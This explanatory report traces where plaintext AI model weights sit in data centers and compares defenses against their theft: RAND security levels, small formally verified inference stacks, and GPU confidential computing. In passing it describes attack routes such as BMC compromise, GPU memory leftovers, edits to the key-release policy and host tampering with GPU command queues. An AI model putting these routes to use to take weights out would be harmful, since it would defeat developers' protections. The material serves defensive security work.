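# The software that handles plaintext model weights in AI training and inference

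## Plaintext weights and the code that can read them

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until an AI model does its job well. A large language model can have a trillion of them. The weights and the architecture, a much shorter description of how the numbers combine, make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights and rents enough computers can run the model without the developer's limits or monitoring, so developers encrypt weights when storing them or sending them over a network. But chips cannot usefully compute with encrypted numbers, so software has to decrypt the weights at some point. The decrypted weights are called plaintext weights, and any software with access to the memory or file holding them can read them. On an ordinary server, a lot of software has that access.

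Weights have to be decrypted for training and inference because both do arithmetic on them, and ordinary ciphers do not preserve arithmetic. Training feeds a model examples, measures its error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, the user's text is converted to numbers, and each piece of output requires a long series of multiplications of those numbers by the weights. Accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, do most of the multiplying. If a cipher turns a weight of 3 into 201, a GPU that multiplies it by an input of 5 gets 1,005, which does not decrypt to 15. Homomorphic encryption does preserve arithmetic, but it is far too slow for models of this size.

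A map helps in placing the plaintext inside a data center. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July as SP 800-239, divide the computing environment into four zones. The computing zone contains the servers with accelerators and the fast links between them. The data storage zone keeps datasets and saved models, much of it in object storage, a kind of store that files each item whole under an identifier and supports only two basic operations, PUT and GET. The access zone faces the outside world and hosts the gateway that routes users' requests to the right servers. Schedulers, monitoring and identity systems run in the management zone. (Buildings, power, staff and the supply chain fall outside the draft's scope.)

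The weights are stored in the storage zone and used in the computing zone. The access zone does not need them, though it is an obvious route for a thief to take them out. The zones can also overlap. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may run inside the computing zone, for instance to serve AI agents, which puts code that handles outside requests closer to the plaintext.

### The path of one shard

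A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per parameter. One byte is a realistic size, since Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift from four- and eight-byte numbers to two-byte formats and increasingly to one-byte ones. The model fits on a server, or node, that has eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, 1,536 GB in all. It takes up 125 GB per accelerator, which leaves 67 GB on each for the intermediate results of conversations in progress. At two bytes per parameter, it would need 2 TB and a second node. In this example, the developer has encrypted the weights with its own key and split them into 200 files, or shards, of 5 GB each.

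A shard starts in the object store. A scheduler such as Kubernetes or Slurm assigns the inference job to a node, and a program on the node, the loader, sends a GET request for the file. If the developer encrypted the shard before upload and keeps the key elsewhere, the storage servers, switches and network cards handle only ciphertext at this stage. Many stores offer to encrypt files for the customer, but then the store's own software handles both the key and the plaintext.

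The node usually writes the shard to a local disk so that it doesn't have to fetch a terabyte again after a restart. The data passes through the operating system's file system, the disk driver and the firmware that runs on the drive itself. If the file stays encrypted, all three handle only ciphertext. Some operators rely on whole-disk encryption instead, which protects the weights if someone steals the drive. However, the operating system decrypts the data on every read, so any program with permission to open the file gets the plaintext.

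The loader next decrypts the shard in host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the server's main processor. It requests the key from a key management service, which releases the key after checking the requester's identity, and then uses a cryptographic library such as OpenSSL to do the decryption. The loader is often part of an inference server such as vLLM, which loads a model, groups users' requests and returns the output. vLLM is built on PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing and running neural networks. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can read the memory of every program on the machine. If the node is a virtual machine, that memory can also be read by the hypervisor, the layer beneath the virtual machine that divides one physical computer into several.

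The loader then copies the plaintext shard piece by piece into a transfer buffer. The GPU driver reserves this buffer in memory that must stay in place, because an operating system may move ordinary memory or write it to disk, which would break a copy in progress. On NVIDIA hardware, the software for this step is CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, with a library in the application and a driver in the kernel. The node now has a second plaintext copy, and releasing the buffer does not necessarily wipe it.

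The shard moves from the buffer to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards. The application calls the CUDA library, which calls the kernel driver, which passes an instruction to the GPU. A copy engine on the GPU then transfers the data without further help from the main processor. GPU firmware also takes part in the transfer. On an ordinary server the data crosses in plaintext, but confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a program's memory from the host system, can encrypt it in transit.

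The weights stay as plaintext in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service, which may be weeks. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the accelerator often has to reload the model's parameters for each piece of output, which is why this memory is so fast and sits in the same package as the chip. The software that handles the weights there includes PyTorch's memory manager, the vendor's mathematical libraries, the GPU programs that do the multiplication, and the firmware. If nothing clears the memory when a job ends, according to Guo and Tomlinson, the next customer on shared hardware may be able to read what the last one left there.

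Finally, NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, joins accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join nodes across racks. During inference, most of the traffic on these links is intermediate results, because each GPU keeps its own 125 GB of the weights. Weights cross the links when one GPU loads a shard and passes it to others, or when a training cluster sends out a new version of the model. Training moves far more. Guo and Tomlinson list gradient synchronization (sharing each chip's corrections to the weights), parameter updates and checkpointing (saving copies during training). A collective communication library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, organizes the exchange. Between nodes it commonly uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

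### The trusted computing base and three classes of code

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base (TCB) for all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or compromise could break a stated security property. For weight theft, that property is the secrecy of the weights. A Kubernetes bug that only stops jobs from starting would matter if the property were availability, but it doesn't affect secrecy. "Trusted" means that the property depends on these components, whether or not they deserve trust.

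The software on the shard's path falls into three classes by its relation to the plaintext.

- Weight-holding code puts plaintext weights in its own memory or files as part of its normal work. An inference server such as vLLM is an example: it could not do its job otherwise.
- Weight-reaching code does not need the weights, but its privileges let it read them. An example is the software on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on a server's motherboard that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine from afar.
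- Ciphertext-only code handles the weights in encrypted form and holds no key. The object store in the worked example belongs here.

The BMC has no AI function, but it can provide indirect access to plaintext weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as running independently of the host's operating system, with the power to change startup settings, install firmware updates and control how the server boots. Whoever controls it can therefore start the server with altered software that can read memory. Guo and Tomlinson also list known weaknesses, including insecure interfaces that give full remote access and attacks that move from the BMC into the host. Firmware on network cards, storage controllers and GPUs raises a similar concern because it runs with high privileges below the operating system and remains after the operating system is reinstalled.

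Configuration can move a program from one class to another. An object store is weight-holding code while it encrypts on the customer's behalf. A network card's firmware is ciphertext-only while it downloads a shard, but may become weight-holding when it later carries plaintext to another node over RDMA. The key management service never touches the weights, but anyone with the key and a copy of the ciphertext can recover them, so it makes sense to count the service as weight-reaching. Ciphertext-only code stays outside the TCB only if the loader checks that nobody has altered the file, which authenticated ciphers allow.

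A model owner who rents machines depends on the data center operator's hypervisor and BMC firmware, which the owner did not choose and usually cannot inspect. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among a model's users, its owner and the data center operator.

### Which thefts the code matters for

Much of the vocabulary for weight theft comes from RAND, an American policy research institute, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with about thirty experts. The report focuses on weights because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Press and research estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways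 to get at the weights, in nine categories that range from guessed passwords to military takeover.

A list of code that can read plaintext weights is of little use against many of the 38 attack methods. An attacker can bribe an employee who has approved access no matter how little software can read the weights. Model distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers, needs no access to the weights. The list matters for attacks that run hostile code near the plaintext or corrupt code already there: exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning stack (the layers of software and hardware beneath a model), tampering with a component before it reaches the developer, or tricking a model into running an attacker's commands. It also matters because software that writes plaintext weights to a file leaves a copy that an attacker could steal.

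RAND cited LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability that researchers disclosed in January 2024. It let one program on a machine extract another's data from GPU memory, possibly including weights. RAND also cited an attack on torchtriton, a component of PyTorch's prerelease builds, which attackers replaced with a malicious package that took sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Guo and Tomlinson date that attack to December 2022. Neither case is a known theft of a frontier model's weights, but both involved the kind of code that the shard passes through. RAND concluded that platforms such as CUDA, TensorFlow and PyTorch were unlikely to be secure, because they have sprawling dependencies or are too flexible.

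In announcing the study, RAND (2024) put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack below 20 percent, and the most capable state's chance above 80 percent. These figures are expert judgments, and most of the experts agreed that attacks specific to AI were very uncertain. The scoring assumed that the victim had only basic, off-the-shelf protection. It also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even without reaching them, so the figures do not measure the chance of stealing the model.

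The same study defined five security levels by the attacker that a system should withstand. Each level has a benchmark, which is a list of suggested measures. The measures for code are stricter at higher levels.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures that concern weights and nearby code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption of weights; a check on a program's reputation before adopting it |
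| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All keys in a key management system; no transport over unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Only simple forms of access to the weights; as little outside code as possible in anything that touches them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the rate of output |
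| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; strong limits on who may supply software |

Two publications have since used the levels as security targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases a data-center standard on the top level and describes that level's attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from NIST's general catalog, against 31 attack vectors that its researchers rate as highly feasible. The researchers expect an organization to need six to twelve months to implement the controls.

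In early December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carried the story and noted that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither is fully at SL3 and that protection against China would take a level well above SL3. Her remarks appear in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

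Specialists disagree about how much of this code must be trusted and what to do with it, and the 2024 benchmarks already reflected that disagreement. The SL3 rule on outside code favors reducing the amount of software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes this approach much further, with purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. It argues that existing technology can deliver them, whereas RAND had judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. Confidential computing, the SL4 measure, aims to deny most of the software access to the weights. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 overwhelmingly backed it as the next step, though it was not yet ready for production. A third approach would leave the software in place and limit the rate of output. The interviewees disagreed sharply about such limits, which some thought hugely useful and nearly free, and others thought ineffective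 and ruinous for legitimate work. A few interviewees thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while a few others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

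## The case for a small purpose-built inference stack

A server that runs one finished model only has to load a fixed set of weights, take in text and return text. The software on an ordinary AI node can also train models, run almost any architecture on many kinds of chip, compile new GPU programs on demand and let engineers log in to debug crashed jobs. A node that serves one trillion-parameter model on eight accelerators uses little of this, but much of the code behind it still runs with access to the plaintext weights. Supporters of small stacks would leave that code out, write the rest just for serving the model, and prove mathematically that the most sensitive parts behave as intended.

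Flaws in large programs are also getting easier to find. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives recent examples. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. On an inference node, that would include access to the plaintext shards in the loader's memory. The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most security-hardened operating systems, which weakens the common argument that years of use have removed the bugs from old code.

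A short program is easier to review, and if it is short enough, engineers can formally verify it. They write a precise specification of what the program should do and prove that the code meets it, and a small separate program checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which can only try some inputs, the proof covers every input that the specification allows.

Inference suits this method unusually well because it has a clean specification, which few large systems have. As Donaldson (2026) notes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes the next token as a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recently began Keystone, a project with colleagues there and at EPFL in Switzerland to build fast inference software and prove that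 it computes exactly that function.

Such a proof would not establish secrecy, because a server could return the right token every time and also write a copy of the weights to a log file. Secrecy needs its own specification, which would have to state everywhere that plaintext weights may go. ARIA includes the confidentiality of weights among the inference stack properties it wants teams to prove.

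### RAND's inference-only data centers

RAND applies the idea to entire secure inference data centers, which combine strict partitions, one-way links called data diodes, and formally verified protocols for traffic between partitions.

Partitions limit what an attacker gains from one flaw. The code that parses users' requests is a likely place for a break-in because it has to handle whatever a stranger sends, but it doesn't need the weights. If it runs in a separate partition, an attacker who takes it over still has to get through the protocol that connects it to the partition holding the weights. That protocol is the natural thing to verify, because it is small and everything has to pass through it.

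A data diode is hardware that carries data in one direction only. A common design is an optical link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse it. Ordinary network protocols do not work over such a link because they require acknowledgments from the receiver, so the software on both sides has to be written for the purpose.

A diode controls only the direction of traffic, not its content. An inference service must return answers, so at least one path must lead out of the partition that computes them. A diode on that path stops an attacker from sending commands back along it, but it would let stolen weights out along with the answers. Keeping the weights in therefore depends on the software that prepares outgoing messages and on any cap on how much data can leave.

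RAND's "concept-to-circuit" engineering method uses a minimal set of purpose-built features and reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance. The rest of the code would therefore be small but not formally verified. RAND's published summary does not name the programs that would handle the weights or give a line count. Any design would still need code to load the weights and run the GPU programs, along with the accelerators' firmware.

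The design comes from RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, directed by Sella Nevo (RAND, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, 2026). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy start with small pilot facilities that support inference but not pretraining, the long first stage of training. The pilots would host sensitive government work and could also serve as emergency shelters for models whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

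Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier systems while defending them against the most capable states. RAND's claim that centers that do both "can be built today" is compatible with this, because it is about the technology, and RAND advises beginning detailed design and prototyping.

Most AI companies cannot rebuild their software from scratch, but much of the software work that Nevo calls for would help them shrink or harden what they already run. He wants the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to give developers better techniques for auditing their code, including the dependencies between components, which developers must understand before they can safely remove anything. He wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop tools that rewrite software while preserving what it does and that replace insecure dependencies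 with verified ones. These tools would build on TRACTOR, a DARPA program for translating C into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. He also wants DARPA to run a formal verification program for frontier AI, with tools that non-specialists could use.

Nevo justifies this work on the grounds that leading AI labs "can have codebases that include up to billions of lines of code". His link for the figure leads to an article about Google's single company-wide code repository. Such a repository includes a great deal of software that never runs near model weights, so the figure doesn't indicate the size of the TCB.

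### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar principle to a whole AI laboratory. Their March 2026 draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-center operators. They describe a network with no outside connections that contains more tightly isolated zones called Weight Enclaves, each in a single physical facility. Any system that needs direct access to protected weights runs in an enclave, which contains "only minimal necessary software".

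The rule for that software adapts a control from NIST's general catalog. The enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Before a program enters the enclave, the organization tests it against the kind of attacker that SL5 assumes and signs it cryptographically. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave.

Requiring the organization's signature would have blocked an attack like the one on PyTorch's torchtriton, because the malicious package would have lacked it. The requirement would fail if the organization had tested and signed the malicious version without noticing the problem. A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't remove bugs that were already there.

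The rule also doesn't limit the software's size. An organization that judged all of PyTorch necessary could test, sign and approve it. A stricter one could approve individual libraries, drivers or kernel functions, which NIST's discussion of the control allows for. The software's size depends on what the organization considers necessary, and Thiergart and colleagues put training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and mechanistic interpretability inside the enclaves. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations, so they need tools that can read weights and intermediate results freely. Training adds code for updating the weights and saving checkpoints. An enclave that supports all of this will hold much more software than one that only answers requests. The draft allows for several enclaves, so an organization could give inference its own, with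 a shorter list of approved software.

Thiergart and colleagues include research because their primary use case is a lab close to fully automated AI research, where a model's value comes increasingly from its work inside the company. The model's experiments would run outside the enclaves, in confined machines with limited privileges, which keeps a lot of fast-changing code away from the weights. But this only works for experiments that do not need the protected weights. A researcher with a new way to train the protected model would have to get the code tested and signed before running it on the weights.

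### What proofs cost

The standard example of verified system software is seL4, a very small operating system kernel. Donaldson reports 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. ARIA counts 9,300 lines of code and puts the effort at roughly 27 person-years. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The effort may be even greater, because Donaldson cites a study suggesting that proofs grow with the square of the size of the statement they prove. On these figures, verifying the software on an ordinary AI node was infeasible, and only a tiny stack could be considered for verification.

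Language models are reducing the work needed to prove software correct. They are good at proposing proofs, and a conventional program checks each one, so a wrong proposal only wastes time. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which off-the-shelf models had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus/Rust and 27 percent in Lean, three languages used for verified software. Donaldson says the models' ability improved sharply in late 2025.

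ARIA has put £20 million into testing whether this works on production software, and Keystone is one of the funded projects. Every eight weeks, an independent team spends a week attacking what the builders have verified. The work is due to end in November 2027.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a smaller trial, in which the verification company and its partner Math, Inc. will attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. The lines implement the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. This is close to the code that would guard the boundary between two partitions, and its size suggests what specialists now regard as a serious test on deployed software. RAND's center conceived and funded the trial. Nevo also helped define the SL5 benchmark, so the benchmark, the data-center design and the trial are not three independent endorsements of the approach.

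A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and a proof checker cannot detect that engineers specified the wrong thing. ARIA adds that the list of threats may be incomplete and that assumptions about the remaining trusted code may fail in use. It says proofs cannot address social engineering, misconfiguration, supply-chain tampering or physical side channels (leaks through effects such as power use). It estimates that attacks using none of these account for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. That share is for all cybercrime and may be quite different for state operations against model weights.

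### Where a small stack runs into trouble

RAND concedes that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make its proposed data centers unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments.

Fixed software is a handicap in a field where developers often change their models and serving methods. Even an unchanging service needs security patches. When the seL4 team added one feature to its kernel, reply capabilities, re-verification took around a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that real programs keep changing and that each change may be as hard to verify as the original program. Their argument is much weaker for software that rarely changes, so the restriction that makes RAND's design commercially unattractive also makes verification practical. Donaldson also sees growing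 evidence that language models can repair proofs after a change. Because the specification treats the weights as an input, an operator could load a retrained model with the same architecture without changing the code or redoing the proofs.

Limited connectivity is harder to get around, and it makes this kind of facility a poor fit for an AI agent with many tools. An agent that searches the web or operates other software constantly exchanges messages with the outside. The operator could run those tools outside the protected partition, much as Thiergart and colleagues do with experiments, and send in only the results. But the model would then produce more outgoing traffic, on the one path where stolen weights could be hidden.

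Nobody yet knows how much speed a small stack would have to give up. Fast servers rely on techniques such as prefix caching, which reuses work for prompts that begin alike, and continuous batching, which adds new requests to a running batch as others finish. Without these techniques, an operator would have to buy more accelerators to serve the same number of users. But they add code beside the plaintext, and that code handles several users' data at once, which Donaldson worries could lead to leaks between customers. Keystone's researchers intend to keep the optimizations and prove that they do not change the answers. In the meantime, a government facility with few users could accept a slower server, but a company with millions of customers probably could not.

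The hardest objection to answer is that the operator still depends on vendor code. An operator can write its own loader and inference server, but the GPU's firmware arrives as a signed binary. The compiler that turns GPU programs into machine instructions also usually comes from the vendor, and a proof about a program's source code doesn't rule out errors that the compiler introduces. Donaldson's group found many previously unknown bugs in several vendors' compilers and translators for SPIR-V, a common intermediate format for GPU programs. ARIA wants to extend proofs down through compiled programs to the hardware, but acknowledges that this is not feasible with today's tools. Processor makers often specify how their instructions behave only in long, ambiguous prose documents, so a proof has no exact specification to start from.

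Thiergart and colleagues suggest a partial defense that would not need the chip maker's cooperation. An attacker may be able to combine individually harmless GPU operations into a sequence that sends data out. An organization could prevent this by merging a model's operations into a few larger GPU programs, verifying that these cannot leak data alone or together, and allowing nothing else to run. They warn in their draft that this may make the software more complicated to build. The vendor's firmware would still run underneath, with access to the memory that holds the weights. They say organizations that want to change this must approach accelerator vendors while a chip's architecture is still under discussion, years before the chip is on sale.

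## The case for hardware that shuts out the host system

Confidential computing prevents most of the software around the weights from reading them, so nobody has to shrink or verify that software to keep the weights secret. The processor encrypts the memory of a chosen program or virtual machine and blocks everything else on the computer from reading it. Engineers call the protected area an enclave or a trusted execution environment. An attacker who takes over the host's operating system finds only ciphertext.

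Hardware that shuts out the host system suits companies that could not accept the fixed software of RAND's proposed data centers. They can patch the host, replace the scheduler and add monitoring tools without changing any code that can read the weights. They may not have to rewrite their applications either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports that the mode runs existing applications unmodified.

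Unlike a smaller inference server, confidential computing also shuts out the data center operator. An enclave keeps the plaintext weights from the operator's administrators, hypervisor and BMC, and can prove remotely to the model's owner which software it is running.

### Joining an accelerator to an enclave

Chip makers first built enclaves into ordinary processors. An accelerator is a separate chip, and the PCIe connection between the two is open to anyone who controls the host. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes two ways to extend an enclave's protection to the accelerator.

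One approach is native support, where the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the simplest version, only the accelerator receives the key to the weights. Software on the main processor just forwards ciphertext, so it needs no enclave. In the other version, there are two enclaves, and the one on the processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 works this way, and its confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

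The other way, for accelerators without such features, is a bridge. Either the processor or hypervisor allows only the enclave to reach the accelerator, or the operator treats a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. The data still travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, and that an enclave made from a whole virtual machine also includes its operating system and services.

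Not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic has been working on a workaround. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small loader, running in a separate virtual machine, that decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The inference server uses the loader as it would an accelerator, so most of the server's code can stay outside the virtual machine, where engineers can change it freely. The loader runs only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

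Anthropic's loader shuts out most of the inference server but depends on the cloud provider's hypervisor and physical security, while NVIDIA's mode shuts out the hypervisor but leaves the inference server inside the protected environment with the plaintext. Anthropic called its design a sketch of early research and said it was too soon to predict what would come of it.

### A confidential launch, step by step

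Suppose the owner of the trillion-parameter model, with its 200 encrypted shards, wants to run it on rented NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

**Measured boot.** The host's hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor creates a temporary key for it. An encryption engine in the memory controller uses that key to encrypt everything the virtual machine, or guest, writes to its private memory. As the guest starts, trusted hardware takes a hash of each stage, including the virtual firmware, the operating system kernel and the startup settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. These hashes, called measurements, reveal an altered kernel but do not stop it from starting.

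The GPU goes through its own secure boot. The driver in the guest sends firmware to the GPU, and a security processor on the H100 checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different channels and directions. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100, 32 of them for the copy engines that move bulk data.

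The GPU also restricts the register window through which the host normally reads the GPU's control registers and memory. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in this window on an H100. Only 0.02 percent (1,042 positions) returned a value in confidential mode, compared with 7.94 percent outside it. NVIDIA does not publish what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones still readable pose a risk.

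**Attestation.** Each GPU carries a unique private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacturing. The GPU derives a second key from this one and the firmware's measurements, then uses it to sign a report of up to 64 hashes. Software in the guest follows a chain of certificates from the second key back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service that none has been revoked, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A match shows that the GPU is genuine and runs known firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. The processor provides similar evidence about the guest.

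The guest creates a new key pair and sends the public key to the owner's key management service inside a signed attestation document. If the measurements in the document match the owner's policy, the service uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. The host relays the reply but cannot decrypt it.

Control of that policy is therefore almost as valuable as the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the policy to allow decryption. An attacker could also start an old version of the enclave that has a known flaw, if the owner has forgotten to withdraw approval for that version.

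The guest downloads the encrypted shards through the host's network and disks, then decrypts them in its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory directly (nor can a network card, which complicates RDMA), so software in the guest encrypts each piece again with a session key and places it in a shared staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches and decrypts the piece.

Gu and colleagues partly inferred this last step. The relevant part of CUDA is closed-source, so they worked out what it was probably doing by watching it fetch the session keys and call OpenSSL.

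The decrypted weights sit in a region of GPU memory that the host cannot read. GPU programs can use only this region, and trying to reach memory outside it causes a fault. The copy engine encrypts whatever it moves out. When the driver frees memory, it sends signed commands to a security processor on the GPU, which wipes the contents. This addresses the leftover data that Guo and Tomlinson warn about. However, the signal that the wipe has finished lacks this protection, so a hostile host could tamper with it.

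A trillion-parameter model needs many GPUs, and in the H100 generation the links between them were the least protected part. NVIDIA's first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several, but it encrypts only PCIe traffic and leaves NVLink in plaintext for speed. Anyone who tapped NVLink could read a shard as one GPU passed it to another. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell, the next generation, to add NVLink encryption. They also outline how GPUs could exchange data without trusting the link. The sender would encrypt the data into a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiver would copy it and decrypt it in its own protected region.

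### What leaves the trusted computing base and what stays

The table applies this to the layers of an inference node. It draws on the reference design in NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* and on the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe.

| Layer | In confidential mode | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data center administrators | Shut out | They control the host, which sees only ciphertext |
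| Host operating system | Shut out | The processor encrypts guest memory against it |
| Hypervisor and launch software | Shut out | They start the guest but cannot read its private memory |
| BMC | Shut out | The design assumes that an attacker controls it |
| Processor's security hardware and firmware | Stays trusted | They enforce the isolation |
| Guest kernel | Stays inside | It manages the memory where the shards are decrypted |
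| GPU driver and CUDA | Stay inside | They hold the session keys |
| GPU firmware | Stays inside | It controls the GPU and protects its memory |
| Python, PyTorch and the inference server | Stay inside | They load the weights and run the model |
| Attestation verifier and key service | Stay trusted, usually outside the enclave | They decide who receives the key |

The excluded host code no longer matters for secrecy, however large it is, but the guest needs its own operating system. NVIDIA's reference design uses a locked-down version of Ubuntu, a common Linux distribution. An operator can strip the guest down, but it still needs a kernel, a driver and an inference server. The Linux flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found would not expose the weights if they were in the host, but an attacker who already had a foothold in the guest could still use them there.

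The inference server inside the enclave also receives users' requests. An attacker who exploits a flaw in how the server handles a request can get inside the enclave, where the weights are in plaintext, without touching the host. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its confidential mode does not protect against vulnerable inference code, a malicious guest image, or an application that logs its own data. Attestation would also not detect a malicious package that the owner had unknowingly built into the approved image, because the hashes would match.

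Moving a guest's software into an enclave also exposes it to an attacker it was not designed to resist, because ordinary programs are written to trust the operating system and devices beneath them. In an enclave, network replies and messages from the GPU pass through a host that may be hostile. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host could pose as a server and exploit parsing bugs in the clients the enclave uses to look up addresses or fetch keys.

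Gu and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in NVIDIA's software and reported them to the company. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the bookkeeping around them readable in shared memory. A hostile host could repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the pointers that mark their place in the queue. They also found that the time taken by some transfers could reveal their size. None of the leaks they confirmed exposed weights, but they could not assess the path that carries the weights because it runs through the closed-source part of CUDA.

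### Checking GPU programs before they load

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of software that must be trusted in NVIDIA's design. The GPU driver is an obvious target, since it is large and decides which memory each GPU program can use. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the driver running but no longer relies on it for secrecy. Before a GPU program loads, a small validator analyzes its machine code to determine which memory addresses the program can reach.

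For example, a program might fill an array with one value, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes one four-byte number, so the 32,768 threads cover 131,072 bytes from the start of the array. The validator derives this range from the code. It then only has to ensure that the array starts low enough for the whole range to fit within the program's own region, and a monitor checks the actual starting address at every launch. Because the validator works on finished machine code, the compiler can be left out of the TCB as well.

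The method works less well when an address depends on data in memory, such as when a program reads a position from one table and uses it to look up an entry in another. The validator cannot bound such an address, so the developer has to add a runtime check. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, has regular addresses and needed no added checks in the tests.

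Two monitors enforce the rest. One runs beneath the guest's operating system and allows only validated programs to launch. The other runs beneath the GPU driver, which has its own virtual machine, and intercepts everything the driver sends to the GPU. For instance, it blocks the driver from giving two applications access to the same private memory. While modeling how the driver starts the GPU, Mai and colleagues also found five security bugs in AMD's Linux driver, which its developers have since fixed.

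Honeycomb took about 32,000 lines of new code. Its trusted computing base (TCB) is about 82,000 lines, more than half of them Rust's standard runtime. Mai and colleagues compare this with about 1.5 million lines for the relevant parts of Linux and AMD's kernel driver, plus nearly 400,000 for AMD's application-side GPU software. Their count excludes the GPU's firmware, which Honeycomb trusts once the hardware has checked its signature.

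The 23 test applications ran between 11 percent faster and 27 percent slower than on ordinary software. Inference with BERT, an early language model, slowed by 2 percent, and training a small GPT model did not slow measurably. Validating all 73 GPU programs for that training run was a one-time step that took 162 milliseconds. Encryption cut the peak speed of copying between host and GPU from 10.63 to 2.20 GB per second because a single processor core did the encrypting.

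These results come from one AMD graphics card with 16 GB of memory and from language models with at most 124 million parameters. They do not show how the approach would handle a trillion-parameter model split across eight GPUs. The prototype also ran the driver's virtual machine without the memory encryption the design requires. The validator limits which regions of memory a program can read and write, but not what the program does with the data. A program that copied weights into the model's output would pass validation, because it is allowed to use the memory that holds both.

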